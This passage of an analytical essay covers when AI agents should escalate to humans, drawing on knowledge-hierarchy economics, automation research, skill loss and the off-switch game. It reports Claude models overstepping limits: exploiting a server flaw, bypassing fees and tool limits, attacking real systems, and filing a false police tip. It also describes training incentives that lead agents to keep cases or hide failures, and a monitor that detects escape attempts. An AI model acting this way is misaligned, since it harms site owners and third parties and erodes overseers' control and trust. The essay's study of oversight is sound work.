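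Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks something, or the user interrupts.

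Anthropic's preferred explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that people switch from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it happens. The rise could instead mean that people abandon oversight once they are used to the agent.

The interruptions show that somebody is watching at least some of the time, but users interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same 32% applies to experienced users, they supply missing context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

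Anthropic adds several caveats. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings pushed newcomers toward approving each action. Nearly all the work was programming, where people can test the results. The shift may be slower in fields where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

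The study doesn't rule out either explanation, because it counts how often users interrupted but not the mistakes they let pass. The testers' results suggest that users lose little when they stop approving every command, since they were catching so few bad ones. We still don't know whether users catch more by monitoring. To find out, researchers would have to plant mistakes in automatically approved sessions and count how many users stepped in.

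Research on people who supervise automated factories and aircraft gives reason to doubt that monitoring will work as agents get better. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a screen on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Most Claude Code turns are far too short for this to matter, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

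#### When Claude stops to ask

Users don't have to notice everything themselves, because Claude also stops to ask. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
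| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of the stops were about what the user wanted, which a more capable model would often still have to ask. Only about one in nine was the kind of yes-or-no request that people approve without reading.

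Claude asks more on harder tasks, which is a good sign but doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic says that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect the numbers. Claude also sorted the stops into categories, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

### Cases that arrive late

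A person who takes over a case also needs to know what has happened so far. Bainbridge described factory operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time for that and has to act on very little information. The procurement manager is in a similar position if an agent negotiates with a supplier for two hours before asking for help. She has to work out what it has already offered, and by then the supplier may be annoyed.

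Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied such handovers in an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The experiment covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 worked without one. Nobody had the agent for the first two weeks. From August 15 to 31, it handled standardized chats for the first group, who dealt with their other chats themselves.

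Software monitored the AI's chats and transferred one to the worker if the customer wanted something the AI couldn't do or became frustrated. Workers could also take over whenever they chose. In either case, the worker had to finish the chat.

The AI shortened standardized chats by about 15% on average, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within a week about as often as before, although an analysis of hourly instead of daily data found an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

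#### Four kinds of chat

The researchers then compared the AI's chats with similar ones that workers without the AI had handled from the start:

| How the AI's chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
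| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The changes in duration are percentages worked out from the paper's logarithmic estimates, so the larger ones differ from the percentages in its text.

Workers could resolve the technical failures with some extra time, much as solvers do in Garicano's model. They did much worse with frustrated customers. These escalations usually came late in the chat, after the frustration had built up. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that the AI and the customer had gone back and forth about seven times before the worker took over, compared with three or four times in the other escalated chats.

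Workers also put less effort into these chats. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten after other escalations, and replied a little more slowly. An AI model that assessed the transcripts classified workers as proactive in 44% of these chats, compared with 57% of the others. They looked for less information and offered weaker solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think workers try less hard when a chat seems beyond saving. Workers may also find angry customers tiring. But one message fewer seems too small a difference to explain a drop of almost a full point in the ratings.

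These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not types of escalation. The researchers matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with others that resembled them in twelve respects, including the type of problem, the worker's past ratings and how upset the customer's first message was. But the matching could not account for what happened after that message. Every customer in the second row of the table became frustrated, while many of the matched customers probably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy if a person had handled the chat from the start, so the table probably overstates the harm of a late handover. In the third row, workers may have picked chats they thought they could save.

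Multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats and adding the results gives a total drop of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the randomized comparison. About two-thirds of the drop comes from chats that nobody escalated, where customers got their problem solved about as often as usual but still liked the chat less. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the AI's style of communication is the reason. Less than a fifth of the drop comes from chats with frustrated customers, so better handovers would recover only a small part of it. The AI's style may have improved since 2024, but workers probably still get discouraged when they take over a chat with an angry customer.

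#### Better work on the other chats

The workers with the AI did slightly better on the chats they handled alone. Ratings of these chats rose by 0.09 points, and the chats were about 2% shorter. The workers switched away from each chat less often and spent about six seconds less attending to other things. The improvement was small, but there were 16 times as many of these chats as standardized ones, and the average rating across all chats didn't fall.

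People can therefore do better work when AI takes some of their routine cases. But these workers still handled about 94% of chats in the usual way, and the experiment lasted only 17 days, so it didn't test what happens to someone who sees only failed chats for a year. Wang, Zhu and colleagues expect that such a worker would notice frustrated customers earlier and step in more willingly, but might become emotionally exhausted and lose touch with customers' ordinary problems.

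The results also give an agent a reason to ask for help early. The share of errors that a person can correct may fall while the agent keeps trying, especially when it is dealing with someone who can lose patience. For example, asking a supplier the same question five times causes annoyance that repeatedly searching old records does not. An agent that escalates only once it is certain of failing may hand over a case that nobody can save.

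### Losing skill through lack of practice

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and seldom-used knowledge becomes harder to recall. But when operators have to take over, something is usually wrong, so they need more skill than normal. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

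Bainbridge's argument applies less to an agent that fails often. She wrote that if alarms go off all day, the operator gets plenty of experience dealing with them, and that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. A manager whose agents get 10% of orders wrong is therefore less likely to lose her skill than one who sees a real failure once a month.

Researchers have known for decades that unused skills fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 1998 review which found that people lose cognitive and accuracy-dependent skills faster than physical ones. The evidence that AI causes such losses at work is much newer and more limited.

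The most discussed study concerns colonoscopies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that, in procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use and 22.4% of the time afterward. A fall of a fifth is large, but it may not mean that the doctors lost skill. The study was observational and followed only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths. The number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomized trial also found that this kind of AI didn't help doctors find more growths.

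Other studies point the same way but are small or informal:

- *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed staff in radiation oncology who used an AI tool to plan treatments. After about six months, some said they had become slower at planning without it. Some clinicians also began to defer to the tool when their own experience suggested that it was wrong.
- In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have differed from the start.
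- *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 people by Shen and Tamkin, in which novice programmers with AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The effect was strongest for those who used the AI passively.

People in the second and third studies were learning something new, so these studies are better evidence of how AI affects beginners than of whether experts forget. In the puzzle study, people also did better with the AI than they later did alone. A company therefore has to test its staff without the AI to find out whether they could still manage without it.

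### Who trains the next experts

Even if today's experts stay sharp, they will eventually need to be replaced. Junior buyers, lawyers and analysts have usually learned by doing the routine work that AI now does, and that work also paid for their training. Firms hesitate to teach skills that workers could take to a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that law firms got around this by billing $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year lawyer, which recovered the cost of training before the lawyer could leave.

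Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. The novice can't afford training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later, so the novice works for less than the work is worth in exchange. AI weakens the bargain because it does the simplest tasks almost for free. A novice is then useful only after learning enough to outperform AI, which leaves the expert with less knowledge to sell. But AI can also make training more valuable by making fully trained people more productive.

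The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), careers are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, there is no such guarantee, and further advances in AI could make whole careers collapse. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a company estimate the ratio by comparing a trained employee's output when using AI with the AI's output alone.

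Suppose an agent alone produces $100,000 of value a year and an experienced buyer working with agents produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold, so the career is safe. If a better agent produces $150,000 alone, the buyer and agents together would have to produce about $408,000 to stay above the threshold. An improvement that raises both figures in the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged, so the danger comes from AI that gets better at working alone without making experts more productive.

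Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers what happens to a whole economy. In this model, novices learn tacit knowledge by working beside experts. Firms automate too many entry-level tasks because they don't bear the full cost of leaving the next generation less skilled. The long-run growth rate of output per person then falls by

Δg = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − ax^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

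percentage points a year. Here g is the growth rate before automation and a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate. The share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge is x, the spread of that knowledge among experts is θ, and T is the number of years people spend as novices and then again as experts. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20.

If firms automate 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. If they automate 30%, it falls by about 0.35 points. In the second case, a one-time 7% gain in output from adopting AI disappears within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

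Ide presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out anything AI might contribute to new discoveries, which could easily outweigh the loss. They also assume that entry-level tasks teach something and that firms don't create new junior jobs. If the displacement lasts only 20 years, growth recovers, but the economy is left with less tacit knowledge. Ide cites one study as early evidence that firms are replacing juniors. In that study, employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13%, while employment of older workers there held steady or rose.

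AI can also give advice that people once got only from experience. In Ide's model, this helps experts who learned too little as novices but gives novices less reason to learn. If a company relied on such advice to supervise its agents, and the AI adviser lacked knowledge that the agents also lacked, the employee supervising them would have nobody else to learn it from.

### Keeping some routine work for people

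Companies can respond by deliberately leaving some routine work to people. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) lists similar measures, such as workplaces without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before people get access to AI, and rules that people commit to a judgment before consulting AI. A clinician in the radiation oncology study plans at least one treatment a week without AI and calls this "sharpening the blade". *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) mentions a recommendation that programming teams hold "manual days".

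How much routine work would people need to keep? The model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a discouraging answer. People's skill grows when they deal with the AI's failures and fades when they aren't involved. If u is the share of cases that people work on, π is the share that the AI gets wrong, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of forgetting, their skill holds steady when

u = γ / (γ + φπ)

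As the AI improves, π falls and people have to work on a larger share of the cases. In the model, that share is more than nine in ten for radiology, which would leave little point in using the AI.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. A buyer surely learns something from confirming that an order is right, and the paper shows that the required share still rises as AI improves unless a correct case teaches as much as a failure. But the rise can be much smaller. Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget:

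| Cases the AI gets wrong | Share people must work on if only failures teach | Share if a correct case teaches a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 33% |

A third of all cases is still a lot, but the share may be the wrong measure, since a person's skill plausibly depends on how many hours they practice. If the company's orders double and its agents handle all the extra ones, the manager's share halves, but the manager practices as much as before and doesn't forget any faster.

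The cost then looks more manageable. Suppose the manager would correct 90% of errors with regular practice and 70% without it. If she spends a share q of her time on practice, she has only 1 − q left for escalations. Practice is worthwhile if

0.9(1 − q) > 0.7

She could therefore spend up to 22% of her time on ordinary orders and still correct more errors overall. Two hours in a 40-hour week would take 5% of her time. If that preserved her skill, she would check 95 errors and correct about 85, instead of checking 100 and correcting 70. The orders she places herself are also useful work. Nobody has measured how much skill two hours a week would preserve, and the drop from 90% to 70% is an assumption.

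Training beginners costs much more, because they need years of such work rather than a few hours a week. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes software that tracks what junior staff can do and gives them tasks at the edge of their ability, even when an AI would be more efficient. A company that did this would pay juniors for work that agents could do for almost nothing, and might then lose them to a competitor. Juniors could accept lower pay for a time after their training, or governments could provide grants and loans, but trainees or taxpayers would bear the cost. Luis Rayo thinks it would be more reasonable for universities to teach general principles well enough that graduates start out more useful than AI alone. That gets harder as AI improves, and lectures can't convey much tacit knowledge.

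Routine practice also may not prepare people for the strangest cases. A manager who places ten ordinary orders a week will remember how the process works, but she may never see a forged export license. Simulated cases can help, and a purchasing department could reuse its past failures as exercises. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide the intelligence.

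## Different aims and decisions reserved for humans

Garicano's model leaves incentives out. Everyone in it wants problems solved, no matter who solves them, so a worker who recognizes an exception always escalates it. A lawyer who earns a fee on each case may prefer to keep a case that should be referred, and so may an AI agent whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks. Such a worker has already recognized the exception, so teaching it to notice its own failures (see "Noticing that a case is an exception") wouldn't help.

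### When a worker gains by keeping a case

Garicano and Santos, in *Referrals* (2004), study a lawyer who takes on an injury claim and finds that it needs more trial experience than he has. Only he has examined the claim, so only he knows what it is worth. He can't let a better lawyer examine it before she pays him, because she might then make a deal with the client and cut him out.

Suppose he could earn $4,000 from a small case and $30,000 from a big one. She could earn $5,000 and $60,000, but each case takes up time in which she could earn $10,000 elsewhere. He should therefore keep the small cases and pass her the big ones. A fixed fee per case can't achieve this. He won't give up a big case for less than $30,000, and at that price he would sell her the small ones too. If three in four cases are small, the average case would earn her only $18,750, so she won't pay $30,000 for each.

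They could share the proceeds instead. If he gets 55% of whatever she earns, he receives $33,000 for referring a big case and only $2,750 for a small one, so he refers only the big ones. But she now keeps less than half of what her work brings in, and he can't see how hard she works. If she works less hard and the case earns $50,000, his share is $27,500 and he is better off keeping it. Garicano and Santos prove that once the best cases are valuable enough, this kind of one-off deal breaks down completely, and junior lawyers keep the cases that most need a better lawyer.

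The problem arises only when cases move up. A senior lawyer who passes work down wants to give away the least valuable cases anyway, so a fixed price works. The problem also disappears when the first lawyer can't handle the case at all. Law firms in different countries refer clients to one another without charge because, for example, a firm in Chicago can't register a trademark in Brazil itself.

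Lawyers can do better by forming a partnership and agreeing in advance how to share the income from all cases, including those a junior keeps. The junior then gains less by keeping a big case, though he also has less reason to work hard on the small ones. Andersen Worldwide, an auditing firm that entered consulting in 1954, shows how hard it is to choose the right shares. At first its partners split all income equally, so auditors readily passed consulting work to the consultants, who felt underpaid. Under an agreement in 1988, the more profitable side gave 15% of its income to the other. An auditor who found a consulting job could now keep all the income by doing it himself or get 15% by passing it on. Auditors began to keep such jobs, and in 1998 the consultants asked for arbitration to split the firm.

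Garicano and Santos chose this example to illustrate their theory, so it is a weak test of it. Records from New York's market in injury claims show that lawyers share fees, but not how many cases lawyers kept when they should have referred them.

### When nobody knows who is an expert

*Referrals* assumes that everyone can see how skilled each lawyer is. In *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2015) instead assume that nobody can observe how hard a problem is or how much anyone else knows. Workers in their model try problems, and those who fail can pay for help or be paid to let an expert take a share of the result.

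People with middling knowledge cause the trouble. If h is 0.8 and knowledge is spread evenly, the formulas in an earlier version of the paper imply that people who can solve up to 58% of problems should get help and people who can solve more than 67% should give it. Those in between should work alone, because the problems they can't solve are too hard to be worth an expert's scarce time. In an open market, however, some of them will pass themselves off as experts, and others will bring experts hard problems while pretending that they are easy. The market can't have both a charge for asking, which would stop people from bringing hard problems, and a charge to experts for the right to advise, which would keep the false experts out.

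Fuchs and colleagues prove that a contract signed before the work starts solves the problem. The expert pays each worker a fixed wage plus a bonus for every problem the worker solves alone, and keeps the rest of the output. With h at 0.8 and a solved problem worth 1, a worker who can solve 30% of problems gets a wage of about 0.10 and a bonus of about 0.78. More knowledgeable workers get a lower wage and a higher bonus. People with moderate knowledge work alone, because as workers they would give up part of what they can produce by themselves, and as experts they would bear the cost of their own failures.

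### What carries over to an AI trained on task success

Training can have a similar effect on an AI agent, even though the agent has no income to protect. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for an order that passes a check and nothing for an order that fails or for escalating. An agent that learned to maximize its points would never escalate, since even a poor attempt has some chance of passing.

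The developer can fix this by giving the agent a fixed credit, say 0.7 points, whenever it escalates. The agent should then escalate every order that has less than a 70% chance of passing. Unlike the fixed fee between lawyers, this credit sorts the cases correctly, because the agent's expected score is lowest on the cases it should give up.

It goes wrong if the points depend on what an order is worth. Suppose a correct turbine order earns 10 points and a correct paper order earns 1, and the agent has a 60% chance of getting each right. Its expected score is 6 points for the turbine order and 0.6 for the paper order, so it escalates the paper order and keeps the turbine order, just like the junior lawyer. To avoid this, the developer has to raise the credit for escalating in proportion to the stakes. That resembles the lawyers' sharing contract, but it doesn't make the manager who answers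 slacken, because the credit is only a number in training and takes nothing away from the manager.

A poor check is harder to deal with. If half of all wrong orders pass it, an agent that is only 40% sure of being right still has a 70% chance of passing (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). The 0.7 credit was supposed to make the agent escalate whenever it was less than 70% sure, but it will now keep any order it is at least 40% sure of. The incentive to keep a job is strongest where the agent can produce something that looks finished. An agent that lacks a password, like the Chicago firm with its Brazilian trademark, gains nothing by keeping the job.

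The bonus for solving problems alone carries over badly for the same reason. It works in the model because a worker can't fake a solution, but an AI agent with the same incentive might learn to hide its failures. The contracts also depend on people knowing their own ability and choosing accordingly, which overconfident agents would do poorly. But a developer can test an AI model on thousands of problems with known answers before using it, which an employer can't do with a job applicant.

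A more useful lesson from the partnership is to make the worker's reward depend on the cases it keeps. During training, developers can audit the orders an agent settled alone and penalize it for any it should have escalated, even those that turned out well. Offering the finished agent a bonus would not have the same effect.

### What developers tell their models about asking

In a post about building agents, Anthropic says that an agent can often look up missing information, but only the user can settle some questions of preference or intent. Anthropic trains Claude to ask by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing rather than assuming. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, also favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

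Anthropic acknowledges in the post that pausing has a downside. An agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness, while one that never stops may misread what the user wanted. Anthropic calls balancing these risks a challenge and doesn't offer a formula. Rewarding an agent for pausing gives it credit for escalating, so too large a reward would produce an agent that asks about everything.

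In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude is filing receipts from a business trip when the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether it should get the expense policy from the company's shared drive, and continues once the user agrees. If saving time were the only concern, Claude should probably have read the policy without asking, since a search takes seconds. The question makes more sense as a request for permission to open the drive. Users can settle many such questions in advance by setting each action to always allowed, needing approval or blocked. For example, they might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

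OpenAI's Model Spec, which serves the same purpose as Claude's constitution, has a somewhat different starting point. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A gap in the instructions therefore gives the model a reason to work out what the person wants, and asking is one way to do that. Anthropic's training more explicitly emphasizes pausing.

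### Working around a restriction

Published rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching pages. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

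Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a Philadelphia police tip form. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

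Missing knowledge might explain some of this. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or do damage with what it submitted, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A new employee with the same list might also wonder whether forms were allowed, but wouldn't need a rule to know that inventing a witness statement for the police is wrong. An agent also doesn't need to know much about a website's owner to see that the owner expects people to pay a fee. If it finds a way around the fee, it has recognized an obstacle and chosen not to escalate. The limits on the fetching tool are more ambiguous, since an agent could mistake them for a technical fault.

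One way to separate the two explanations is to supply the missing fact and see whether the behavior changes. Anthropic did this when it assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then edited one transcript to make it clearer that they were not. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway, which a lack of knowledge can't fully explain.

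A model can have a different aim without having a secret plan. The models never departed from the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. They seem to have given the task too much weight and everything else too little, as an employee paid only for closed cases might. The experiment covers one model and one transcript, in a setting where the instructions called for an attack, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also considers the October cases much less severe, but they fit the same pattern and happened during ordinary tasks as well as tests.

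If an agent withholds exceptions it has recognized, making it easier to ask questions won't lead it to report them. Someone or something else has to identify them, as Taylor's assistant did when he marked up the manager's reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. After the October cases, Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

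### The off-switch game

So far the worker and the manager have had different aims. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims only to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let U be the plan's value to the human, with 0 for switching off. A rational human lets the plan go ahead only if U is positive. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

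Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner in Good's theorem. It is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan will turn out well.

Suppose a purchasing agent is considering an order that will gain the manager $1,000 if she wants it and lose her $2,000 if she doesn't. If the agent is 80% sure that she wants it, ordering at once is worth $400 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth $800, because she stops the order whenever it would be a mistake. The next table shows how the gain from waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. The last column assumes that she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time:

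| Chance that she wants the order | Gain from waiting if she never errs | Gain if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $400 | $340 |
| 95% | $100 | $47.50 |
| 99% | $20 | −$30.50 |
| 100% | $0 | −$50 |

An agent that is certain what to do neither gains nor loses by waiting for a human who never makes mistakes. If the human is fallible, the agent does better to bypass her once it is more than about 97% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

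In their own version, the human errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is best when

σ²E[π′(U)] > |μ|P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises as plans get better. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. The right side is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on just five statistics.

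A developer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because the robot would then be useless. It is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess doubt reduces its value more when it has many options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself. A purchasing agent with access to years of old orders has many such sources.

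#### The same decline in the hierarchy

In the knowledge hierarchy, escalation also becomes less frequent as the AI learns to solve more of the problems. It declines sooner there because the manager's time costs money. When the AI is 99% certain, her decision is worth only $20, even if she never errs. If she needs three minutes at $9 each, asking her costs $27, so the AI should act without asking.

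But an agent can stop asking without disabling the off switch. In the game, these are a single decision, because the robot either waits for the human or acts in a way that she can't stop. In a purchasing department, the agent can place the order and leave the manager free to intervene. The switch takes none of her time until she uses it. Saving her time is therefore a good reason for the agent to ask less as it learns, but not a reason to resist when she steps in. It has a reason to resist only if it is confident that she will be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same danger, that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

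The game also assumes that the robot cares about U. An agent that cares only about completing its task gains nothing by learning that the manager doesn't want the order, however uncertain it is. We can therefore infer little from the result about agents like those that attacked real systems while acknowledging that they might do harm.

### Can efficiency justify lasting human control?

Together, the hierarchy and the off-switch game suggest an argument that efficiency alone can't justify keeping humans in charge forever:

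1. Escalating a case increases output only if the human can improve the decision.
2. She can improve it only if she knows something that the AI doesn't, about the world or about what people want.
3. AI will keep learning both kinds of thing.
4. Her time has other uses, and she sometimes spoils a decision that was right.
5. At some point, therefore, nearly every escalation will cost more than it gains.
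6. An organization that cares only about output should then stop escalating.

AI will keep learning most technical knowledge, but it is less certain to keep learning people's preferences, because people form some of them only when asked. New choices will keep coming up, so the number of useful questions may never reach zero, though it could become very small.

Her time may also become less valuable if AI does her other work better than she can. Escalations that had not been worth her time could then become worthwhile again. But she would still make mistakes, and she might prefer to work less.

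The argument's most important weakness is its unstated assumption that the AI wants what the organization wants and that the organization knows this. If the organization isn't sure, human control works as insurance. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents are pursuing a different aim in a way that would cost $5 million, and that human oversight would prevent 80% of the loss. The oversight is then worth $4,000 a year even if it never improves a purchase. This is still an argument from efficiency, and it would no longer hold if someone showed that the agents' aims were right. Good performance doesn't show that, because an agent with a slightly different aim can perform well for years before the difference matters. Human control could therefore remain efficient long after the AI knows more than the human does.

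The argument also relies on models in which only output matters, but people may care who makes a decision as well as how it turns out.

### Reserving some decisions for people

One response is to reserve some kinds of decisions for humans, however competent the AI becomes. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarized, Garicano gave three reasons why AI cannot hold authority in an organization. People don't share private information with a decision-maker they don't trust. Somebody has to pay when an agent breaks a contract or harms a third party. And when people can't tell whether an outcome is right, they judge whether the process was fair.

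Some of these reasons will probably last longer than others. Trust depends partly on knowledge, and people may come to confide in AI as readily as in a boss, or more readily if it keeps what they say confidential. Liability depends on the law, which could make a company pay for whatever its agents do, even when no human was involved in the decision. Procedural fairness is the hardest reason to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. A supplier that loses a contract after 20 years may accept the decision from a person who has listened to its side, but resent the same decision from an agent that was more likely to be right. But some people might come to see a consistent machine as fairer than a manager who has favorites.

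A company can work out what it costs to reserve decisions for humans. If the manager decides on 20 supplier terminations a year and spends half an hour on each, at $9 a minute, the company spends $5,400 a year, plus whatever it loses when she decides worse than the agent would have. The company may think this worth paying to treat its suppliers fairly, but reserving 20,000 paper orders would be much harder to justify.

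Reserving a class of decisions for humans also protects against an agent with different aims, provided that the agent doesn't choose which decisions are reserved. An agent can overstate its confidence to get past a threshold, but it can't terminate a supplier if the software blocks terminations without the manager's approval. Companies still have to watch for workarounds, such as an agent that keeps the contract but stops placing orders.

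The other response is to accept that escalation should shrink. People would set the aims and limits, audit a sample of the work and keep the power to stop it, while agents settled nearly all individual cases. This suits purchases that are easy to check and affect nobody outside the company. It is riskier where nobody can tell for years whether a decision was right, because audits would find problems too late. It also depends on people still being able to take over, though they may have had little practice.

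A company can combine the two by letting routine escalations decline and keeping a list of decisions that people always make. The list has to stay short, because a manager with 200 reserved decisions a day will approve most of them without reading them, and a supplier who asked for a fair hearing will get an agent's decision that no person has reviewed.
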